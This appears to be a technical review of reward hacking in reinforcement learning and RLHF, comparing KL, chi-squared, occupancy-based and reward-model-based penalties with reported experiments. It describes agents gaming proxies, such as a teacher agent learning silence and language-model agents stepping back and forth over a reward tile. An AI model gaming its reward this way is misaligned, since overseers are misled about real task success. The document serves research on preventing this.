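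The universality *u* is the share of questions for which the checker accepts the same wrong answer. For example, *u* is 1/64 if the checker accepts "17" only for 6 × 7, and 1 if it accepts "17" for every question. The hack fraction ρ is the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, averaged over the questions. Δρ is the change in ρ from the base policy, where ρ is about 0.13. The best policy under a KL penalty has a Δρ of exactly zero for any β.

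Without a penalty, Δρ depended strongly on *u*, although the checker always accepted the same number of wrong answers. At *u* = 1/64, Δρ was −0.104, so training removed most of the hacks, and accuracy reached 0.974. At *u* = 1, Δρ averaged +0.028, with large differences between runs, and accuracy reached only 0.840. Tripling the learning rate raised Δρ at *u* = 1 to +0.600, which means most of the accepted answers were hacks.

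This happens because one network answers all the questions. If the checker accepts "17" for one question and rejects it for 63, training makes "17" less likely on those 63 and, through the shared parameters, somewhat less likely on the one where it passes. If the checker accepts "17" for every question, training on each one makes it more likely on the others. Li and colleagues confirmed this by giving each question its own copy of the network, after which *u* made almost no difference.

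Adding a KL penalty at *u* = 1/64 undid the benefit. As β rose to 0.3, Δρ went from −0.104 to zero and accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821. (The 0.978 differs from the 0.974 above because Li and colleagues retrained the base policies for this test.) Most of the loss comes from the mix of accepted answers. The hack fraction was about 0.13, so accuracy could not have exceeded about 0.87 even if the checker had accepted everything the policy wrote. The rest comes from answers the checker rejected, because a strong penalty also limits how far the policy can concentrate on accepted ones.

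The same pull toward the base policy's mix should help when training would otherwise amplify a hack, as it did at *u* = 1 with the higher learning rate. The value of a KL penalty in RLVR therefore depends on whether the base policy's mix is better than the one training would reach, which a designer who can't measure correctness won't know.

Repairing the checker avoids that choice, but the result depends on which errors the repair removes. Li and colleagues trained a base policy with both kinds of hack and compared two repairs that removed equally many accepted wrong answers. Accuracy was 0.987 when the repair removed the hack that worked on every question, and 0.909 when it removed the scattered ones. At the higher learning rate, the difference grew to 38 percentage points. The checker's score was at least 0.973 in all these runs, so the lower accuracy could not be detected from that score.

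The experiment is tiny, and Li and colleagues planted the hacks themselves. They suggest that differences in *u* could explain why some studies find that RLVR amplifies hacks and others find that it only carries over hacks the base policy already had. Hint copying in Moya and colleagues' task fits this idea, since it worked on every prompt and training amplified it. But *u* counts only identical wrong answers, so it leaves out a shared method that produces different ones. Nobody has estimated *u* for the language models in the studies that disagree.

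## When does a KL limit fail even though it is obeyed?

In several of the experiments above, a KL penalty of the right strength kept training from collapsing. But two kinds of failure can happen even when the policy stays within a tight KL limit, and tuning β prevents neither. One happens when the base policy only imitates the behaviour that the designer trusts. The other happens when the proxy overrates a few very rare outputs so much that the policy can raise its average reward while hardly changing.

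### Close to the imitator, far from the person

A language model's base policy is a predictor that has learned to imitate the people who wrote its training text. A designer may trust those people never to do certain harmful things. But Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that a KL limit keeps the agent close to the imitator, not necessarily to the people.

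Their simplest example amounts to a person who always places a coin tails up and an imitator that does so 99% of the time. Training an imitator reduces the person's KL divergence from the imitator, which here is only ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the person, because the agent sometimes places the coin heads up and the person never does.

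Watching the person for longer would teach the imitator about the coin but would not prepare it for new situations. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealized Bayesian imitator, which considers every computer program that might predict the person's actions. The imitator gives each program an initial weight, which halves with each extra bit of the program's length, and updates the weights on the evidence.

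Suppose one program predicts the person well, and a second makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, then predicts whatever maximizes the proxy reward. Both fit all the evidence so far equally well. If the second program is 30 bits longer, the imitator must still give it about a billionth of the first one's weight. An agent that behaves as the second program predicts therefore has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most 30 × ln 2, or about 21 nats, over the rest of its life.

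The theorem is that after any unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the highest possible proxy reward while its KL divergence from the imitator stays within a bound. That bound depends on how much code it takes to describe the event, the reward function and the target reward, not on how safely the person behaves. (The printed theorem divides by ln 2 where the proof supports multiplying by it, so the printed bound is true but looser than necessary.) The agent can also follow the imitator until the event occurs and save its whole KL budget for afterwards.

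More training data helps very little. Some simple events will already have occurred in the data, but others are always still to come. The trillionth time step, for example, is easy to describe and happens only once. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so a safe KL budget can hardly grow either.

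The result matters only if near-maximal proxy reward is harmful and the agent is capable enough to find a policy that earns it. The ideal imitator is also impossible to compute, so experiments are needed to determine whether real language models behave similarly.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in conversation with a student. The language model Mixtral-8x7B, without any reinforcement learning, played the student and was also the teacher's base policy. A small classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

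They first tried an ordinary KL penalty with a fixed coefficient. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they made the penalty strong enough to prevent that, the agent learned little. They then built a hard KL limit of 10 or 20 nats per conversation into the policy. At each token, the network set how much of the remaining budget to use, and the program mixed the agent's proposed probabilities with the base model's to use that amount.

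The 20-nat agent learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Empty turns are short, so many of them fit into one conversation, and the agent fit in still more by leaving out the blank lines between turns. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. After that, the base model also gave continued silence a high probability, so staying silent added very little divergence. The 10-nat limit was too tight for a complete switch to silence, but the agent used nearly all of it to make a partial switch.

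GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the first agent's transcript.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The margins of error are between about 2 and 5 percentage points, so both agents were clearly worse than the base policy according to this judge. No humans checked its judgments. Cohen and colleagues ran four 10-nat experiments but discarded one because its agent learned to earn much less reward than the others. The 10-nat results therefore cover only agents that successfully optimized the proxy.

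The agents may have behaved very differently from the people whose writing Mixtral, the base policy, imitates. A 10-nat limit lets an agent always behave in a certain way only if Mixtral does so in at least one in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in real conversations respond even that often with repeated silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, Mixtral overestimated how often people do this, and the agent exploited the error. But they did not measure how often it happens in the training data, and the 10-nat agent was not always silent.

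The experiment supports only part of the theory. The agent steers an imitator into silence, a simple behaviour that people would rarely show. In the theorem, the harmful behaviour is simple because a short program can search for whatever maximizes the reward, whereas silence is simple without any such search.

### Total divergence matters more than the average per token

Developers often track the average KL divergence per token. This average can hide a one-time switch like the teacher's, because the switch adds a fixed amount of KL divergence that is spread over more tokens as the output gets longer.

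Cohen and colleagues trained the agents further on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average budget per token. Empty turns stayed about as common for the 10-nat agents and became more common for the 20-nat agents, because more of each conversation came after the switch. If the average budget per token determined behaviour, empty turns should have become rarer.

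A KL limit of 10 nats over 256 tokens and one of 20 nats over 512 tokens both average about 0.04 nats per token, but only the second is large enough to allow the full switch to silence. At that average, a 10,000-token conversation would be allowed about 400 nats. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend thinking about the total.

### An imitator that asks for help

They propose replacing the base policy with a more pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda introduced in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. Suppose one model gives three actions probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and another gives them 60%, 0% and 40%. The pessimistic imitator takes the first action 60% of the time and never takes the other two. The remaining 40% of the time, it asks the person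 what to do.

As long as the set contains a correct model of the person, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. The agent's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the person, so any limit on the first also limits the second. If the person would never take an action, the agent can't take it either.

This method makes the imitator cautious. Suppose the correct model starts with a weight of one in a million and the designer wants 99% confidence that it always stays in the set. The threshold for keeping a model must then be below one in 100 million, so a great many wrong models may also stay in, and each can block actions. The imitator asks for help less over time, because the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum, but the requests may never stop. For example, a probability of 1/√*t* at step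 *t* satisfies this condition and is still 0.1% at the millionth step.

Nobody has tested this remedy, because the imitator is intractable to compute and no faithful approximation is known. A group of separately trained models might approximate the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this when a catastrophe is possible, because the group could leave out an important model.

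They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman agent achieves. One commenter on a LessWrong post about *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* raises this objection, arguing that people can recognize a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even when they would never have taken the steps that led to it. Another replies that an imitator's model of normal behaviour may generalize to new situations about as well as a reward model does.

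Later work, also theoretical, places the pessimism in the agent's beliefs about its rewards. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, study a Bayesian agent whose actual rewards lie between 0 and 1 but which believes that a reward of −*L* is possible. After a long run of high rewards, the agent avoids novel schemes, and it hands control to a safe mentor when its predicted value falls too low. With *L* = 1,000, a 1% chance of one such negative reward outweighs nearly ten steps of perfect reward.

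*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment with a reward model trained to be pessimistic. Policies trained on the original reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but policies trained on the pessimistic model did better without the penalty.

### When the proxy has heavy-tailed errors

The second failure can happen even if the designer trusts the base policy completely. It depends on how quickly very high rewards become rare. A reward *r* has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential, which means that

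e^(*sx*) × P(*r* > *x*) → ∞ for every *s* > 0.

For example, the tail 1/*x*³ is heavy. It gives a reward above 10 a probability of one in a thousand, and a reward above 100 one in a million. The light tail e^(−*x*) gives about one in 22,000 and 4 in 10⁴⁴.

Kwa and colleagues show how a policy can exploit a heavy tail. The policy makes outputs that score above a high threshold *t* more common, while keeping relative probabilities the same among the outputs above *t* and among those below it. If the outputs above *t* make up a share *c*/*t* of the policy's outputs, they add at least about *c* to the average reward. By the approximation given earlier, the KL divergence is at most about (*c*/*t*) × ln(1/*p*), where *p* is their share under the base policy. Under a heavy tail, ln(1/*p*) grows more slowly than any multiple of *t*, so the KL divergence goes to zero as *t* rises, however large *c*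 is.

The table shows this for the 1/*x*³ tail, starting at *x* = 1, when the share of high-scoring outputs is raised to 1/√*t*. The base policy's average proxy reward is 1.5.

| Threshold *t* | New share above *t* | Times likelier than before | Average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 1% | 10¹⁰ | about 150 | 0.22 |
| 10⁶ | 0.1% | 10¹⁵ | about 1,500 | 0.034 |
| 10⁸ | 0.01% | 10²⁰ | about 15,000 | 0.0045 |

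The proxy reward grows without limit while the divergence shrinks toward zero. In the last row, the policy draws from the base policy's ordinary outputs 99.99% of the time. If the true reward has a light tail, such a small divergence can hardly change its average, so the gain in true reward goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, though the policy need not end up worse than the base policy.

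No choice of β prevents this. The formula for the best KL-penalized policy divides by *Z*, the base policy's average of exp(*r*/β). Under a heavy tail, that average is infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no maximum. A fixed KL budget may also fail, because once rare hacks dominate the proxy reward, the agent gains more proxy reward by using its budget on hacks than on quality.

When rewards have a light tail, a small divergence allows only a small gain. For example, if rewards are normally distributed, a divergence of 0.0045 nats can raise the average by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper limit, is independent of the proxy's error, and both have light tails.

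### Light tails are not enough

Independence is a strong assumption. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true rewards follow a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for true rewards beyond 1 in either direction and noisy for those between −1 and 1. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with lucky errors. (They put the limit of the average true reward at 0, but it is 1, because outputs near the top of the noisy range need slightly less luck. Either way, it stops rising.)

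Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse two kinds of dependence between the true reward and the proxy's error. If the two are jointly normal and the true reward varies more than the error, selecting for a high proxy score still raises the true reward without limit. In their other case, the error has a heavy tail and large errors tend to accompany low true rewards. Selecting for a high proxy score then drives the true reward to its minimum, which is worse than not optimizing. The true reward falls faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter, because in this example a large error is then stronger evidence of a low true reward.

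### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, one based on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts by the chat model Llama 2 7B. They then compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which should settle on a steady value if the tail is heavy.

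Pythia's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Random tokens are a poor substitute for a sensible base policy, so Kwa and colleagues give the Llama result more weight and conclude that the tails are probably light.

Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method designed for attacking language models. The best sequence they found was so improbable under Llama that producing it 1% of the time would take about 13.35 nats of KL divergence. Doing so would raise the average reward by only about 0.026. They could search only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so more extreme scores may exist.

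Light tails make it harder to explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true reward, as in their counterexample, so that the features that produce large errors also make answers worse.

### Could training find such a policy?

A proof that a harmful policy exists doesn't show that training will reach it. In the first row of the table, the base policy produces a suitable output once in 10¹² attempts, so training would almost never encounter one by chance. To reach the harmful policy, training would need a series of small steps that each raise the reward.

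Kwa and colleagues produced this kind of failure by training Pythia 1B with PPO. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward and made the proxy by adding a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the text contained the word "the". The training program adjusted the KL penalty to hold the divergence near a target. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than normal. Later it filled its answers with the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. The error was artificial, and they note that clipping the reward would have prevented the result.

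In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made the reward tails heavier in two ways. In one, they raised the size of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of the answers but turns scores of 2 and 3 into 256 and 6,561 at the 8th power. With a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed. They kept β at 1 throughout, so the transformation may also have weakened the penalty relative to the reward.

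In the other experiment, the heavy tail came from weaknesses in a reward model. A policy learned to attack the reward model with strings of tokens that didn't have to make sense as text. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of its scores became heavier than a normal distribution's, and the rating from a separate reward model rose and then fell. This is closer to a natural failure, but Zhang and colleagues set it up as an attack, and the reward model never received the prompts. In both experiments, penalties that penalize large increases in probability more heavily than KL does avoided the decline.

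Developers might notice the problem during training. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the blog version of the argument, pointed out that rewards large enough to change the policy despite being rare should stand out as outliers. The authors agreed and changed their description of detection from possibly "impossible" to "difficult". They still worry that future agents might work out the reward function and exploit it without having done so in training.

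### Why a fixed quantilizer escapes

Each row of the table requires making some outputs at least ten billion times more likely. A 0.1-quantilizer can't make any output more than ten times more likely, so it would raise the average proxy reward only from 1.5 to about 3.2, and outputs above 10⁸ would still be very rare. If the error is independent of the true reward, the quantilizer also does at least as well as the base policy on true reward, because the higher an output's true reward, the less the error has to add for the output to reach the top tenth.

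The protection depends on keeping *q* fixed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true reward's, the average true reward of outputs above a proxy threshold approaches the base policy's average as the threshold rises without limit. They saw a similar effect in simulations of best-of-*n* with up to 65,536 draws. With normally distributed errors, the true reward kept rising. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it began to fall after about 100 to 1,000 draws in five of six combinations. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, it never rose noticeably.

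Clipping the proxy reward also removes the heavy tail, but it can introduce a new error if the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns have heavy tails, so clipping the agent's reward would leave it with no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

A quantilizer helps less with the imitator problem, because it caps actions relative to the imitator's probabilities, not the person's. It still limits how far an agent can exploit the imitator's mistakes. If the base model produced a silent teacher in one conversation out of 22,000, a 0.1-quantilizer that ranked whole conversations would produce one in at most one out of 2,200, while a KL budget of 10 nats would allow one in every conversation.

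## Does it help to measure the distance from the base policy differently?

A KL penalty has two weaknesses that a different measure of distance might fix. It only lightly penalizes making a very rare action common. And when an agent takes many steps, the usual version compares the actions that two policies choose in each state, but not how often they reach that state. Laidlaw and colleagues changed the penalty in both respects. In simulated traffic and glucose control, their penalty recovered about 85% of the possible gain, whereas an ordinary KL penalty recovered none of it in glucose control. But they chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward.

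### Charging more for rare actions

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π(*a*)/π₀(*a*). Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, minus 1:

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π(*a*) (π(*a*)/π₀(*a*) − 1).

The base policy stops the car on the on-ramp one time in a hundred, so a policy that always stops it has a KL divergence of 4.61 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 99. If the base policy stopped it one time in a million, the KL divergence would triple to 13.8 nats, while the chi-squared divergence would rise about ten-thousandfold.

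A limit on chi-squared divergence therefore restricts rare exploits much more tightly. If an event has probability *p* under the base policy and *x* under the new one, then

(*x* − *p*)² / (*p*(1 − *p*)) ≤ χ².

A 0.1-quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of 9 from the base policy. If the base policy performs an exploit with probability 0.001, any policy within that divergence limit performs it at most 9.6% of the time. For a one-in-a-million exploit, the maximum is 0.3%. With a KL limit equal to the quantilizer's 2.30 nats, these maximums rise to about 43% and 20%. The quantilizer itself has much lower maximums of 1% and 0.001%.

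### Counting where the agent ends up

The other change concerns what the penalty compares. A policy's occupancy measure is how often it visits each state and takes each action there:

μ(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(*s*ₜ = *s*, *a*ₜ = *a*),

where γ is slightly below 1 and makes later steps count for less. A policy's expected reward is the sum of μ(*s*, *a*) × *R*(*s*, *a*), so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same under any reward function *R*. Policies with similar action probabilities can earn very different rewards.

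In glucose control, for example, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that is only a little more likely than the base policy to give slightly less insulin, so its action probabilities stay close to the base policy's. But the small reductions add up, and the patient's typical glucose level ends up far outside the healthy range.

For example, suppose an agent starts in a good state, and the base policy has a 1% chance at each step of moving permanently to a bad state. With γ = 0.99, the base policy spends about half its discounted time in the bad state. A policy that doubles the chance to 2% has a KL divergence from the base policy of only 0.004 nats per choice, but spends about two thirds of its discounted time in the bad state.

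Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar example to prove that penalties on action probabilities can't guarantee an improvement. Their proof covers KL, chi-squared and a wide family of other divergences, however the designer scales them. For each one, some environment has a policy that scores better than the base policy after the penalty but earns less true reward.

The distinction disappears for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, because its answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. It could matter for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

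### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy by its positive correlation with the true reward under the base policy. Calling that correlation *r*, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) χ²)).

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. The χ² divergence compares the two policies' occupancy measures.

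The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The quantity "proxy − *r* × true" then has a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching policies can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². So the proxy gain can exceed *r* times the true gain by at most √((1 − *r*²) χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

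Making the bound as high as possible means maximizing

expected proxy reward − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − *r*²),

where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. The weight λ is 0.87σ for a correlation of 0.5, 0.44σ for 0.9 and 0.14σ for 0.99. Even a very good proxy needs a noticeable penalty.

In the running example with rare exploits, the correlation is about 0.53 and λ is about 0.25. The resulting policy makes exploits about six times as likely as the base policy does, and its true reward averages 0.69. That recovers about 38% of the possible gain, compared with 9% for the best KL penalty. The bound guarantees an improvement of at least 0.10, and the actual improvement is 0.20.

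The bound is often too weak to guarantee any improvement. A policy's proxy gain cannot exceed √χ² standard deviations, and the bound is positive only if the gain is more than √(1 − *r*²) times that maximum, or 44% of it when *r* = 0.9. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where some policy beats the base policy on both rewards but no policy makes the bound positive. No policy then beats the base policy on the penalized score, so the designer avoids reward hacking but may gain nothing.

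Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation. This gives a tighter bound:

true gain ≥ *r* × proxy gain − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

In the running example, the tighter bound guarantees 0.14 instead of 0.10. The two bounds are positive for the same policies, so the tighter one doesn't certify any additional policies as safe, but it can rank the safe ones differently.

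### Estimating the distance

For a chatbot, a program can calculate how likely each policy was to write a given answer. In a simulator, nobody can directly calculate how often a policy visits every state. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate this with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Their algorithm, ORPO (occupancy-regularized policy optimization), repeats these steps:

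1. Run the current policy and the base policy, and record the states and actions.
2. Train the discriminator to recognize which policy each record came from. If training succeeds perfectly, its output *d*(*s*, *a*) is the logarithm of the ratio of the two occupancy measures.
3. Estimate χ² by averaging exp(*d*) − 1 over the current policy's records.
4. Subtract (λ/√χ²) × exp(*d*) from the proxy reward of each recorded step.
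5. Update the policy with PPO on the adjusted rewards.

If a car is parked on an on-ramp, that step almost certainly came from the optimized policy, so it gets a large penalty. Exponentiating the discriminator's output can produce very large numbers, so Laidlaw and colleagues cap the penalty and drop the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating χ².

The guarantee holds only if the estimates are accurate. Laidlaw and colleagues found that they were accurate in the glucose simulator. Liu and colleagues found that the original algorithm's policies still visited some situations that the base policy never reached. They argue that the algorithm updated the discriminator too few times. Training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced these visits.

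### Results in five environments

Besides traffic and glucose control, Laidlaw and colleagues ran experiments on a pandemic simulator, the tomato-watering gridworld and RLHF. In the pandemic simulator, the agent sets the level of lockdown from test results, and the proxy leaves out the political cost. In every environment, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and optimizing it without a penalty pushed the true reward below the base policy's.

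The table shows the median true reward over five runs at the best coefficient for each penalty, with recovered gain in brackets. "State" penalties compare only the states the policies visit, and "state-action" penalties also compare the actions they take there.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 | 5.86 |
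| No penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 (70%) | −73.4 (−3%) | −12.20 (1%) | 6.33 (18%) |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 (73%) | −74.8 (−8%) | −12.29 (0%) | 6.24 (14%) |
| State KL | −1.34 (70%) | −58.4 (49%) | −10.24 (21%) | 7.07 (45%) |
| State chi-squared | −2.18 (7%) | −54.7 (61%) | −10.68 (16%) | 9.07 (120%) |
| State-action KL | −1.25 (76%) | −48.9 (81%) | −11.73 (6%) | 6.86 (37%) |
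| State-action chi-squared | −1.15 (84%) | −47.6 (86%) | −11.17 (11%) | 9.17 (124%) |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 | 8.54 |

In glucose control, nearly all the benefit came from using occupancy measures. With KL, switching from action probabilities to state-action occupancy raised the share of the possible gain recovered from about −3% to 81%, and chi-squared added only another 4 percentage points. Chi-squared had its clearest advantage over KL in the tomato gridworld, but only with occupancy measures. In traffic, the state penalty recovered 7% of the possible gain with chi-squared and 70% with KL, though the KL runs varied so much that at least one must have collapsed. When applied to action probabilities, the two divergences gave almost the same results in every environment.

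The pandemic results are poor for every penalty. The best recovered only about 21%, although training on the true reward produced a far better policy. The base policy imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments used. A much better policy may differ too much from these strategies for a distance penalty to allow it.

In the RLHF experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy trained on a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward. The base policy had a true reward of 16.37, and the policy trained without a penalty had 9.16. The best chi-squared penalty reached 16.94 and the best KL penalty 16.81, a small difference given how much the KL runs varied.

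Chi-squared was more consistent, however. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the five chi-squared policies beat the base policy in 52% to 54% of comparisons. The KL policies' win rates ranged from 12% to 54%, so at least one run had collapsed even at the best coefficient.

### Choosing the coefficient without seeing the true reward

The main weakness of these results is that Laidlaw and colleagues tried 7 to 14 coefficients per penalty in the simulators and reported the one with the highest true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that a real designer couldn't choose a coefficient this way. Laidlaw and colleagues also published the results for every coefficient, so readers can see how much the choice mattered.

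The next table gives the recovered gain for the state-action chi-squared penalty, with coefficients as multiples of σ. "Worse" means clearly worse than the base policy.

| Coefficient | Traffic | Glucose | Pandemic | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 32% | worse | 1% | 79% |
| 0.5σ | 67% | 74% | −1% | 103% |
| 0.2σ | 84% | 86% | 1% | 124% |
| 0.1σ | 69% | 60% | 2% | 123% |
| 0.05σ | worse | worse | 6% | 119% |
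| 0.02σ | worse | worse | 11% | worse |
| 0.01σ | worse | worse | worse | worse |

A designer who used 0.2σ everywhere would have had the best result in three environments and done no harm in the fourth. That is encouraging, because σ depends only on the proxy and the base policy. But 0.2σ was chosen in hindsight, and the margin for error is narrow. A quarter of that strength was disastrous in traffic and worse than doing nothing in glucose control. Some failures also don't show up in the medians. In traffic at 0.1σ, the results varied so much between runs that at least one must have collapsed.

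The theoretical formula gives 0.2σ only if the correlation is about 0.98. For less accurate proxies it gives a stronger penalty, which would have lost much of the gain in traffic. In theory, the best policy under a penalty of σ can't be worse than the base policy, whatever the correlation, so the glucose failure at σ probably came from inaccurate distance estimates or unstable training.

There is no comparable rule of thumb for setting the coefficient of an action-level KL penalty. The best coefficient was about 0.3σ in the tomato environment, 1.25σ in traffic and 6σ in glucose control.

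In RLHF, chi-squared was also much easier to tune. It beat the base policy at five neighbouring coefficients spanning a hundredfold range, from 0.0008 to 0.08. KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. For language models, ease of tuning is probably a better reason to use chi-squared than its slightly higher peak.

Liu and colleagues propose a way to choose *r* without using the true reward. They train a policy for each of several values of *r* and keep the one with the best worst-case reward. Their policies had better worst-case rewards than ORPO's, and similar true rewards. But the worst case depends on the correlation the designer assumes, and they acknowledge that it is unclear which worst case is meaningful when nobody knows the real correlation.

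If an exploit is closer to the base policy than a good policy is, and also has a higher proxy reward, it will score higher at any penalty strength. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method that doesn't measure distance. When the agent gets a surprising reward, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without. It then scores both copies with the agent's current estimates of reward, and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower.

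In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, this method did about as well as training on the true reward. But the agent needs some initial experience free of hacking. For the gridworlds, the researchers collected it in versions of the tasks without the exploit, which requires knowing what the exploit is.

### Measuring distance inside the reward model

KL and chi-squared penalties on a language model both depend on the exact words of an answer, so they can penalize an unusual but harmless phrasing as much as an exploit. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how unusual the reward model's internal representation of an answer is.

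They first train a reward model, InfoRM, that compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, *h*. Training rewards it for keeping information that predicts people's preferences and penalizes it for keeping anything else. Their penalty, IBL (information bottleneck latent regularization), is the distance of *h* from the base policy's typical answers:

IBL = √((*h* − *m*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *m*)),

where *m* is the average of *h* over the base policy's answers and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. With a single number, this is just the distance from the average in standard deviations. If the base policy's answers average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an answer at 16 has a penalty of 3. Training then maximizes the proxy reward minus γ × IBL, where γ now sets the strength of the penalty.

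Miao and colleagues chose this measure because answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were consistently outliers in InfoRM's features. The pattern was much less reliable in an ordinary reward model, so the penalty may not work without InfoRM.

The experiments compared IBL with a KL penalty on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using InfoRM as the reward model for both methods. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the table shows how often it preferred those from each method. The remaining comparisons were ties.

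| Model | Helpfulness prompts: IBL / KL | Harmlessness prompts: IBL / KL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57.0% / 13.0% | 30.0% / 24.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.7% / 15.9% | 33.3% / 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.2% / 17.0% | 31.6% / 27.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.4% / 16.8% | 32.0% / 26.0% |

IBL's advantage over the KL penalty was large on helpfulness and small on harmlessness. The amount of hacking helps to explain this. For Llama 2, IBL beat InfoRM without any penalty by only 28.2% to 24.2% on helpfulness, but by 39.2% to 16.3% on harmlessness. So there was little hacking to prevent on the helpfulness prompts, and the KL penalty seems mostly to have held the model back. On the harmlessness prompts, where hacking was more of a problem, the KL penalty did nearly as well as IBL.

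These experiments have no gold reward model, and GPT-4 both identified the hacked answers and judged the results, so they can't show how much true reward either penalty preserved. IBL also scores each answer separately, so unlike KL, it barely penalizes a policy that always gives the same typical answer to a prompt, even when the base policy's answers vary widely. Miao and colleagues suggest using the share of outlying answers to tune the penalty and to decide when to stop training.

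### Untested on language-model agents

Occupancy penalties should matter most for agents that act over many steps, but there appear to be no published tests of them, or of chi-squared penalties, on language-model agents. The closest evidence comes from *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), which used GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to play text versions of safety gridworlds.

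In one game, the agent is meant to steer a boat around a track and gets a reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned a proxy reward of about 22, while their true reward stayed near zero, compared with about 50 for completing laps. Before training, the models scored badly on both rewards, without this gap.

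An occupancy penalty might discourage this exploit, because the agent spends nearly all its time on two tiles. But it wouldn't teach the agent to complete laps. Çağatan and Zhao report that the models never tried the lap-completing strategy during training, and keeping an agent close to a base policy that never completes a lap doesn't encourage it to start.

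## Can training be stopped at the right moment?

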